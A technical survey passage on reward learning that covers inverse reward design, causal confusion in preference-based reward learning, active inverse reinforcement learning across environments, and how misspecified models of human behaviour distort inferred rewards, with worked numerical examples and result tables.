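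Worst-case planning, unlike maximizing expected reward, depends on where the features' zero point is set. Suppose path X scores 5 more than path Y under one weight vector and 1 less under another. If the features are measured so that Y always scores 0, the worst case for X is −1 and the robot takes Y. If they are measured so that X always scores 0, the worst case for Y is −5 and the robot takes X. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the planner needs a reference to set it. Of the three references Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of their training and test maps.

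They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four versions:

- In the side-effect version, the robot had one indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the proxy's weights were random.
- In the reward-hacking version, it had two sensors that agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
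- In the raw-observation version, the robot had no lava indicator. Each terrain produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target supplied the proxy.
- In the classifier version, the robot first sorted the same kind of readings into dirt, grass or target, and the proxy put weights on those labels.

Robots using inverse reward design touched lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that optimised the proxy literally, in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking versions. The raw-observation results were similar, although none of the robot's features represented lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with no category for lava will often label at least one lava square as the target, and the inference then uses labels that don't distinguish that square from the target.

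These results support the inference better than they support the planner. Counting contacts with lava leaves out any loss from detours, and a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner by comparing variants on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results for those two versions may be somewhat too favorable. They acknowledge that a robot of this kind would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. The method also works only if the candidates include the true reward or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the engineer wants.

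Another response is to gather evidence from more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the engineer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one posterior over the true reward, assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. The robot then plans with the posterior mean. This reduces the uncertainty instead of guarding against it, but only for features that appear in at least one training environment.

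### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that an inferred reward function can test well on data it was not trained on and still fail badly, so such a test can miss these errors. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that is only correlated with what matters.

Their learner inferred rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, using the Boltzmann model with two options. To get trajectories of varying quality, they added different amounts of noise to a policy trained on the true reward. They then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. This gave 52,326 training comparisons and 1,770 test comparisons from separate trajectories. They trained a neural network to learn the reward, then trained a new policy on the network's output for a million steps.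 The three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | True return: learned reward | True return: true reward | Success: learned reward | Success: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
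| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned rewards, not from policy training. In every task, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, by 45.0 to 3.4 in the reaching task.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it, the rewards −|d| and −d are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so comparisons of ordinary feeding attempts cannot distinguish them. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the first is −10 and the second is +10. The network had learned something like −d, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speed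 was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

The environment stayed the same throughout these experiments. The policy reached new situations because it was optimised for estimated reward, which was high in some states that the training data did not cover. This resembles the optimiser's curse, but averaging over more data of the same kind would not remove the error.

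Tien and colleagues tested which conditions made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant features such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the network had misjudged the effect of a relevant feature, the spoon's position. The scratching policy still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant features. It improved sharply when the network received a feature for whether the robot had just scratched successfully, which suggests that the network could not compute this feature from its other inputs.

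Hiding a relevant feature was also very damaging. In a feeding experiment, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network could observe the food, but only 4% when it could not, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without observing the food still succeeded 99% of the time, so that information was necessary for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

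Noise in the comparisons lowered the quality of the policies while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Rewards learned from noisy comparisons had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect comparisons on the states in the training data, but a larger one on the states that the policies went on to visit. The hand-built Mirage reward showed the same pattern.

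Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but it made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. They see more promise in collecting new comparisons as the policy reaches new states. Their evidence comes from three tasks with synthetic labels, so it shows that high test accuracy can hide a very harmful error, but not how often this happens.

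A policy can fail in a similar way even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Correcting the reward estimate would not help, since these agents trained on the true reward.

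### Scores from the training environment

Testing the policy is a stricter check than testing the reward's predictions, but it covers only the environment where the test is run. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, illustrate this with a robot that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user gives a short path and a smooth one weights of 0.5 each. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally far from the truth. For one goal, A has a regret of 0.08 and B has 0.52. For another, A has a regret of 0.17 and B has none. A test with only the first goal would therefore favor A, the worse estimate for the second.

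Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that relative reward, the true reward collected as a share of the most that was available, can be high in a training environment yet arbitrarily close to zero in some test environments.

To find out how common the problem is, they drew 100 random weight vectors at a time and treated each as an estimate of a user's true weights. They then correlated the estimates' relative reward in one environment with their relative reward in others. The average correlation was 0.44 for path planning, 0.48 for a driving simulator and 0.80 for a robot arm that serves drinks. For some users and environments the correlation was negative, as low as −0.57 in the driving task. If only the ranking of the estimates matters, the driving result is better, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. Because the estimates were random, many were far from the true weights, so the correlations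 may not hold for estimates fitted to a user's behaviour.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

If one environment leaves part of the reward undetermined, the learner can ask to see the demonstrator in another. Watching the person in the rewired building would soon show whether they want the button or the warm room. Earlier work showed that, under the maximum causal entropy model, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which environments the learner should pick when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

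In this setting, the environments form a finite list and have the same states, actions and true reward but different transition probabilities, which the learner knows. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a rationality parameter that the learner also knows. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment from the list and sees m demonstrations in it. It aims for a reward estimate whose largest loss over the list is as small as possible. The loss includes the entropy bonus, and the learner acts on its estimate as randomly as it assumes the demonstrator does.

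The method measures how much the demonstrator's policy in an environment would change if the reward weights moved slightly in a given direction. If the policy would not change, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about that direction. The learner adds up the information from the demonstrations so far, then picks the environment that would reveal the most about directions that are still uncertain. This calculation depends on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of it.

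Once this warm-up is over, the largest loss shrinks in proportion to

d⋆ d / (nm)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a version of d adjusted for the noise in the demonstrations. The guarantee requires the warm-up to take up no more than half of the rounds, and it limits how many demonstrations per round count. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d, which is worse if many of them are redundant.

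Quadrupling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the error in the weights and cuts the loss to a quarter. The loss falls faster because it depends on the square of the error. A learner that acts with some randomness shifts its choices gradually rather than abruptly, so a small error causes very little loss.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for the directions that matter there but that none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reduce this term. For example, if only the new environment contains lava, the learner cannot infer the reward for lava from those demonstrations.

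Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations drawn from a list of ten environments, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list. In one set of lists, the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were very unusual. The losses below are multiplied by 100.

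| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the list of environments was evenly varied, seeing several of them made a large difference, but choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when the list was uneven. Inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions there, so an inferred reward does not always transfer better than a record of behaviour.

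In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling's result with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, although the main guarantee does not cover it. All the environments were small enough for exact calculation, so the results do not yet show that the method works with rewards learned by neural networks.

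Villin and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes. If the demonstrator's true rationality parameter is c times the assumed one, the learner's estimate approaches c times the true reward. The mismatch then adds a loss of at most the order of

(c − 1)² × C

where C depends on the true reward and the environments. Being wrong by 20% therefore adds up to four times as much loss as being wrong by 10%, and no number of demonstrations removes it. The proof covers only small mismatches. With the trajectory length of 100 and the rationality parameter of 20 used in the experiments, and a fully identifiable weight vector of length 1, its condition holds only if c is within about 0.0005% of 1. The quadratic growth is thus a result about very small errors, and the proof does not establish it for the much larger ones that human demonstrators are likely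 to produce.

This loss arises because the learner chooses with some randomness, so the scale of its estimate determines how often it takes the worse option. A learner that always followed the best policy under its estimate would lose nothing from this mismatch, because it only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task, the estimate instead approaches a reward with the wrong relative weights. Villin and colleagues' bound also covers small mistakes of this kind, limiting the added loss to a constant multiple of the demonstrator's own loss from the mistake.

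## How a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred reward

Villin and colleagues could limit the harm from a demonstrator's mistakes only when the mistakes were small. No behavioural model describes people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model always leads to a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude that it does under reasonable assumptions. Skalse and Abate conclude instead that an arbitrarily small error in the model can allow a very large error in the reward.

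### Measuring the two errors

In Hong and colleagues' setting, the learner is given the reward function except for one or more numbers, θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal. It picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of behaviour.

They measure the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's true behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the demonstrator takes, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. If a person takes tea half the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is

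0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.02

The divergence is zero only if the model is exactly right. It is infinite if the demonstrator ever does something the model rules out, so assuming strict optimality makes it infinite for any demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and the inferred θ. They chose this over regret because a learner usually infers a reward to use it somewhere new. In some environments, a tiny disagreement between two rewards causes a large loss, so they could not bound regret without knowing where the learner will act. They acknowledge that a small change in θ may not always produce a small change in the reward. They also assume that the correct behavioural model would recover θ exactly from the data, so the wrong model is the only source of error.

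### A tiny model error that reverses the inference

Their first theorem is a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every θ, yet the squared error between the true and inferred θ is more than half the largest that the allowed range of θ permits. The theorem also requires each observed action to be the demonstrator's single most likely action, so the error does not depend on the demonstrator having taken unlikely actions.

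Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1 and the learner sees one setting, 0.7. The learner assumes that someone who wants warmth tends to choose high settings, with probability density 2x at setting x, and that someone who wants it cool tends to choose low ones, with density 2(1 − x). At 0.7 the densities are 1.4 and 0.6, so the learner infers that the person wants warmth. In fact the person wants it cool and chooses as the learner assumes, except that one time in a thousand they set the dial within an interval around 0.7 that is a millionth of the dial wide. This raises their density at 0.7 to about 1,000, so a learner with the correct model would treat that setting as overwhelming evidence that they want it cool. The divergence between the two models is only about 0.006, because the person so rarely makes this exception.

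Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The quirk has to occur at exactly the observed actions and only under the true reward. The person in this example also sets the dial somewhere else 999 times out of 1,000, so 0.7 is their most likely setting only in that no other point has a higher density. The construction needs continuous actions so that the interval can be as narrow as necessary. If the person could choose only tea or coffee, a divergence of 0.006 could not change the probability of either by more than six percentage points.

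### When the reward error shrinks with the model error

Their second theorem is positive. If the behavioural models are strongly log-concave, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The average divergence is evaluated only at the true θ and weights each state by how often the demonstrator visits it. So a model can be badly wrong about states the demonstrator never visits without weakening the bound.

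Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve then has a single peak and no flat stretches. Suppose θ is how much more a person values tea than coffee. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curve bends at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing tea. If θ lies between −2 and 2, this rate is lowest at the two ends of the range, so c is 0.105 and 2 / c is about 19.

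With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. At the true θ, the learner's model fits the data worse than the correct model does, and the shortfall is exactly the average divergence.
2. The learner's preferred θ cannot fit better than the correct model, so moving to it from the true θ improves the fit by at most the average divergence.
3. Because of log-concavity, moving away from the best-fitting θ worsens the fit by at least c / 2 times the squared distance. That distance can therefore be no larger than the bound allows.

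This argument requires only the learner's model to be log-concave. The demonstrator can behave in any way, which is why the quirk at 0.7 stops mattering once the learner has seen enough of their other settings. Hong and colleagues' proof for finite data has a gap. They drop a term because they treat it as a divergence, which cannot be negative, but the actions in that term come from a different policy, so it can be negative.

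The bound can be close to the actual error. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee by 2 but grabs a cup without looking 10% of the time. They then take tea 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%. A learner that doesn't account for the careless grabs infers a preference of 1.68. The divergence is 0.0064, so the bound on the squared error is 0.12, and the actual squared error is 0.10. This error is harmless if the learner only has to choose between tea and coffee. If the preference θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the bound would be about sixteen times weaker, because a person who almost always takes tea behaves nearly the same whether they prefer it by 4 or by 5.

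Log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A person who always goes up might therefore have a θ of 1 or 9, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

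### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two common biases. In the first, the demonstrator has false beliefs about how the environment works. People underestimate inertia, for instance, and overestimate their control over chance events. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the next-state probabilities the demonstrator believes in and those the learner assumes, adding up the absolute differences. The average divergence is then at most

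2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The second bias is myopia, which means discounting the future more steeply than the learner assumes. If the demonstrator's discount rate is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the second bound is 400. With a divergence that large, the model would on average give the demonstrator's actions about e⁻⁴⁰⁰ times their true probability, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The bounds show that the error approaches zero as the bias does, but not that it is small for a realistic bias.

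### Tests in a gridworld and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues simulated both biases on three 8-by-4 grids to see how large the error is in practice. The agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3, at the risk of falling into lava on the way, or stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the reward at the goal, which it estimated within a range of 1 to 4.

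A demonstrator who underestimates the chance of slipping takes the dangerous route to the goal more often. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the risk will attribute this to a higher reward at the goal. A myopic demonstrator prefers the nearby waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. In all three grids, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. As the belief became more wrong, both the reward error and the divergence grew much faster in one grid than in the others.

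The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who misjudged the power of the engines and others who had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as in the grids.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls, and trained a single policy to imitate all ten. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before reaching it. The researchers then gave the learner behavioural models that mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation policy in different proportions. The more of the imitation policy the model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad.

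This is encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. Each mixture moved the model towards the policy that had generated the data. In practice, a researcher who adds one bias to a model may leave out another that offsets it. Training one policy on all ten players also removed the differences between them. In every experiment, the learner had to find only one number within a known range, so the error could never become very large.

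The harm from a given parameter error also depends on the task. In the grids, estimating the goal's reward as 2.5 instead of 3 does no harm unless it makes the learner stop at the waypoint. In Lunar Lander, an error of more than half the pad's width makes the spacecraft miss the pad.

### Robustness for every possible reward

Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is. Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the one that actually generates the behaviour. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

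- If the learner could infer R₁ from the behaviour of someone whose true reward is R₂, meaning f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- The same holds when the model is right: if f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is at most ε.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are different.

The distance is STARC, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

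The assumption of strict optimality fails the second condition when ε is small, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently. This model is therefore not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate some. Skalse and Abate prove that they are ε-robust exactly when the biased demonstrator acts as an unbiased one would with a reward within ε of the true one.

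A wrong β causes no error on this test, because it only rescales the inferred reward. If a person with β = 1 prefers tea by 2, a learner that assumes β = 2 and knows exactly how often the person chooses tea will infer that the person prefers it by 1.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only misspecification of the Boltzmann model that leaves the inferred ranking exactly right. The true β may differ from one reward function to another, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose that choosing well gains a person 2 at breakfast and 3 at dinner, and that their β is 1 at breakfast but 0.5 at dinner, when they are tired. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers gains of 2 and 1.5. It still chooses correctly at both meals, but if it can help with only one, it picks breakfast, and the person gains 2 instead of 3.

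### Small changes in the observed policy

A learner never knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, so a behavioural model should ideally be robust to any sufficiently small change in that policy. Skalse and Abate show that a model has this robustness only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1, so the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, which are both continuous, fail it.

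People choose almost at random when they only slightly prefer one option. With β = 1, a person who prefers tea by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.01 takes tea 49.75% of the time. The two rewards rank the drinks in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but an error of half a percentage point in the predicted choice rate is enough to mistake one reward for the other.

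Skalse and Abate show that requiring every reward to have a certain minimum size does not prevent this problem, which can also occur when rewards are large. If the rewards are 100.01 for tea and 100 for coffee, the person is still nearly indifferent, because almost all of each reward is a constant that affects no choice.

### A loan that one discount rate makes harmless

The results on discounting are more troubling, because they do not depend on low stakes. Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only at the discount rate it was built for. Suppose someone shapes a reward at rate g₁ and another agent evaluates it at rate g₂. The added reward is

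g₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [g₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g₁ − g₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless at g₂. The rest is a real change in the reward, equal to the difference between the rates times the potential of the next state. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, the change is 10 each time the agent enters that state.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping at one place on the way. Suppose that reward A gives 5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. Reward B is the same, except that on the detour the agent gains 990 when it arrives at the stop and loses 1,000 when it leaves, one step later.

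| Value at the start | Discounting at 0.99 | Discounting at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, under A or B | 5 | 5 |
| Detour, under A | 0 | 0 |
| Detour, under B | 990 − 990 = 0 | 990 − 980 = 10 |

At a discount rate of 0.99 the loan is worth nothing, so a learner that assumes this rate cannot tell A from B, however much behaviour it observes. If the person's reward is A and they discount at 0.98, they will usually go direct, and both rewards will fit their behaviour perfectly. But at 0.98, B makes the detour better than the direct route by 5. If the learner has settled on B and someone then corrects its discount rate to 0.98 without repeating the inference, it will take the detour and lose 5.

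Moving the two rates closer together does not solve the problem, because a larger potential can make up for the smaller difference. With rates of 0.99 and 0.9899, a potential of 100,000 again leaves 10. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, a model that ignores potential shaping is not ε-robust to any error in the discount rate, for any ε below 0.5. All three standard models ignore potential shaping. Skalse and Abate also point out that estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so some error in this rate is almost unavoidable.

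A wrong belief about the environment's dynamics has the same effect, because redistributing reward over successor states is harmless only if the transition probabilities are right. For example, a learner that assumes a coin is fair can add a bet to any reward that adds 500 on heads and subtracts 500 on tails, without changing the expected reward it calculates. If heads comes up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 10 on average. Again, a smaller error about the coin can have the same effect if the stakes are higher. Restricting rewards to depend only on the current state and action would exclude the bet but not solve the whole problem, because the average effect of potential shaping also depends on the transition probabilities.

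### Where the wrong discount rate does harm

These theorems compare the rankings of all policies, but a learner may never need most of the ranking. A Boltzmann learner avoids this problem in the original environment if it plans with the same discount rate and dynamics it assumed during inference. Its estimate reproduces the observed policy exactly, so the action it values most in each state is the one the demonstrator takes most often. In the loan example, it goes direct whether it has inferred A or B. Its regret equals that of always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action. This is zero if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational at their own discount rate, even if the learner assumed a different one.

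The learner inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. If someone underestimates the danger of lava and usually walks beside it, the learner will always walk beside it. Once the learner changes its discount rate, moves to another environment or loses access to the demonstrator's favourite action, it has to rely on parts of the ranking that may be badly wrong.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Both analyses cover myopia, and their results differ but are compatible because they consider different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues show that the reward error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate, while Skalse and Abate show that even the smallest error in the rate can allow a large error in the reward. In Hong and colleagues' grids, only the reward at the goal is unknown, so the learner cannot represent a reward that is given at another square and later taken back. Skalse and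 Abate allow every transition to have its own reward, so such temporary rewards are possible and can be of any size.

Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward in real problems. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring distance between parameters, and for leaving open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues treat whether the data identify the reward as a separate question from whether the model is right. The loan example is evidence against separating them, because the ambiguity between A and B is harmful only when the discount rate is wrong.

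The damaging cases may be unrealistic, since Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers every reward and a single strange example is enough to break it. In their longer paper, they consider whether extra assumptions would restore the guarantee. Assuming something about the true reward does not help by itself, because for every true reward there is a distant one that fits the behaviour equally well. Giving the learner a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit does not help either, because the true reward could be any of the others. Restricting both the true reward and the learner's candidates to the same limited set may help. For instance, if no two candidates could differ by a potential of more than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate would leave a difference of at most 0.1, which is too small to reverse a preference of 5. But the restriction is only safe if the true reward is in the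 set, and the reward of someone who really does borrow 990 and repay 1,000 would not be.

A different restriction limits the effect of small changes in the policy. Suppose every candidate reward, once standardised by removing shaping and redistribution, has a size between two fixed positive limits. The demonstrator's choices then always matter, but only by a bounded amount. Within this set, each Boltzmann policy corresponds to exactly one standardised reward. A continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse, so a small enough change in the policy can cause only a small change in the reward. This argument does not establish how small the change must be, and it assumes that the discount rate and the dynamics are correct.

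Hong and colleagues' result is therefore a better guide for a learner with a few well-chosen features whose weights the demonstrations can determine. A neural network that can give almost any reward to any transition is closer to the case that Skalse and Abate study. Results on Bayesian inference in general are similarly split. Hong and colleagues cite one proof that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and another that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

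### Learning the behavioural model from the same behaviour

To avoid relying on a wrong behavioural model, the learner might try to infer the model from the demonstrations along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this fails if the learner has one body of behaviour and looks only for the simplest combination of model and reward that explains it. Some combinations fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants, and a preference for simplicity does not rule them out.

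A person who always takes tea may like tea and choose what they like. They may equally well hate tea and always choose what they hate, or have no preference and take tea out of habit. All three explanations predict that the person will keep taking tea every morning, so more observations cannot show which one is correct.

A learner can't identify a person's reward just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. For any explanation in which the person pursues a reward, there is another that predicts the same behaviour, in which they avoid the opposite reward, and its description is longer only by a couple of minus signs. The true explanation may even be longer than a false one, because a realistic account of human forgetfulness, impatience and false beliefs takes far longer to write down than the rule "always takes the best action". A learner that prefers short descriptions will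 tend to adopt that rule and treat every mistake as something the person wanted. To avoid this, the learner needs some assumption that does not come from the behaviour, such as that people usually choose what they prefer, or that certain known actions were mistakes.

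## Experiments with wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Some wrong assumptions about how people choose harm a learner far more than others. In the studies below, the most harmful are assumptions that the demonstrator had foresight, options or intentions that they lacked. The learner then mistakes a limitation for a preference, and further demonstrations make it more certain of the mistake. Assuming too little about the demonstrator mostly means that the learner gets less information from the demonstrations than it could.

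Nearly all of these experiments use simulated demonstrators. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter must know the true reward to score an inferred one, and with a real person the experimenter would have to infer the true reward too. The studies use different measures, so their numbers can be compared only within a study.

### Biases mistaken for noise

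Chan and colleagues start from the standard calculation of Q-values, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and takes the best action. They change one part of this calculation at a time to create eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One is the ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator. Others overestimate their control over chance, expect good luck too often, judge an experience by its best moment, or look only a few steps ahead.

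The first test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. The learner knew everything except the rewards in three states. Each of these rewards could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed its posterior exactly. The test scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner certain of the truth scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 64 candidates scores ln 64, or 4.16.

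When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias, the bias often helped it infer the reward. Seven of the eight kinds of demonstrator had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. For example, a perfectly rational person who prefers tea takes it every time, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the learner can infer the strength of the preference from the frequency.

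When the learner instead treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its log loss rose by much more than any of the biases themselves had changed it. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

In a small gridworld example, a person walks over ice with holes in it and can reach one reward at the bottom or another at the top. If they plan at most four steps ahead, they don't see the top reward, so they walk to the bottom one whatever the top one is worth. The learner assumes that they saw both and infers that the top reward can't be much better.

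Suppose the bottom reward is worth 1 and the top one 4, with no discounting or slipping. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would choose the bottom reward about once in ten trillion trips. A learner that assumes the person behaves this way and sees one such trip becomes practically certain that the top reward is worth less than 4, so it goes to the bottom and gets 3 less than it would have at the top. A learner that ignored the trip and considered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely values for the top reward would expect 2 there, go to the top and get the full 4.

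Log loss can exaggerate the harm because it grows without limit as the learner becomes more confident in a wrong reward, even if that reward leads to the same policy as the true one. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues also measured true return. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars and plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner is given this number. One method computed a posterior over four possible weights on speed, and another produced a point estimate of all the weights. Return is scaled so that driving straight on at constant speed scores 0 and driving optimally scores 1.

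| Steps planned ahead | Log loss of the posterior | Cosine similarity of estimated and true weights | True return from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned furthest ahead drove much the same under all four weights, so the posterior stayed almost exactly at its starting entropy of ln 4 = 1.386. The point estimate for this driver was about 70 degrees away from the true weights but still earned 86% of the available return. The most accurate estimate did not earn the highest return. Each planning horizon had only one case. The search for the point estimate also started from the true weights, so these returns are probably higher than a learner would get in practice.

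The learner does not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still had a lower log loss than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that modelled a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse, also did better. The short list of candidate rewards probably helped, as it did in Hong and colleagues' grids.

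### Options the person did not have

A learner also has to assume a choice set, the options the demonstrator chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and flashy, and the other is cheap and dull but holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

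Suppose a shopper who wants value gets a reward of 3 from the dull pack and 1 from the flashy one, while a shopper who likes flashiness gets 1 from the dull pack and 3 from the flashy one. The learner gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and assumes β = 1. If the shopper compared both packs, they would buy the flashy one 12% of the time if they wanted value and 88% of the time if they liked flashiness. The shopper in the table wants value.

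| Packs the shopper noticed | Packs the learner thinks they noticed | Pack bought | Probability of "likes flashiness" after one purchase | After five such purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy | Both | Flashy | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Flashy | Flashy | Flashy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | Dull | Dull | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | Both | Dull | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

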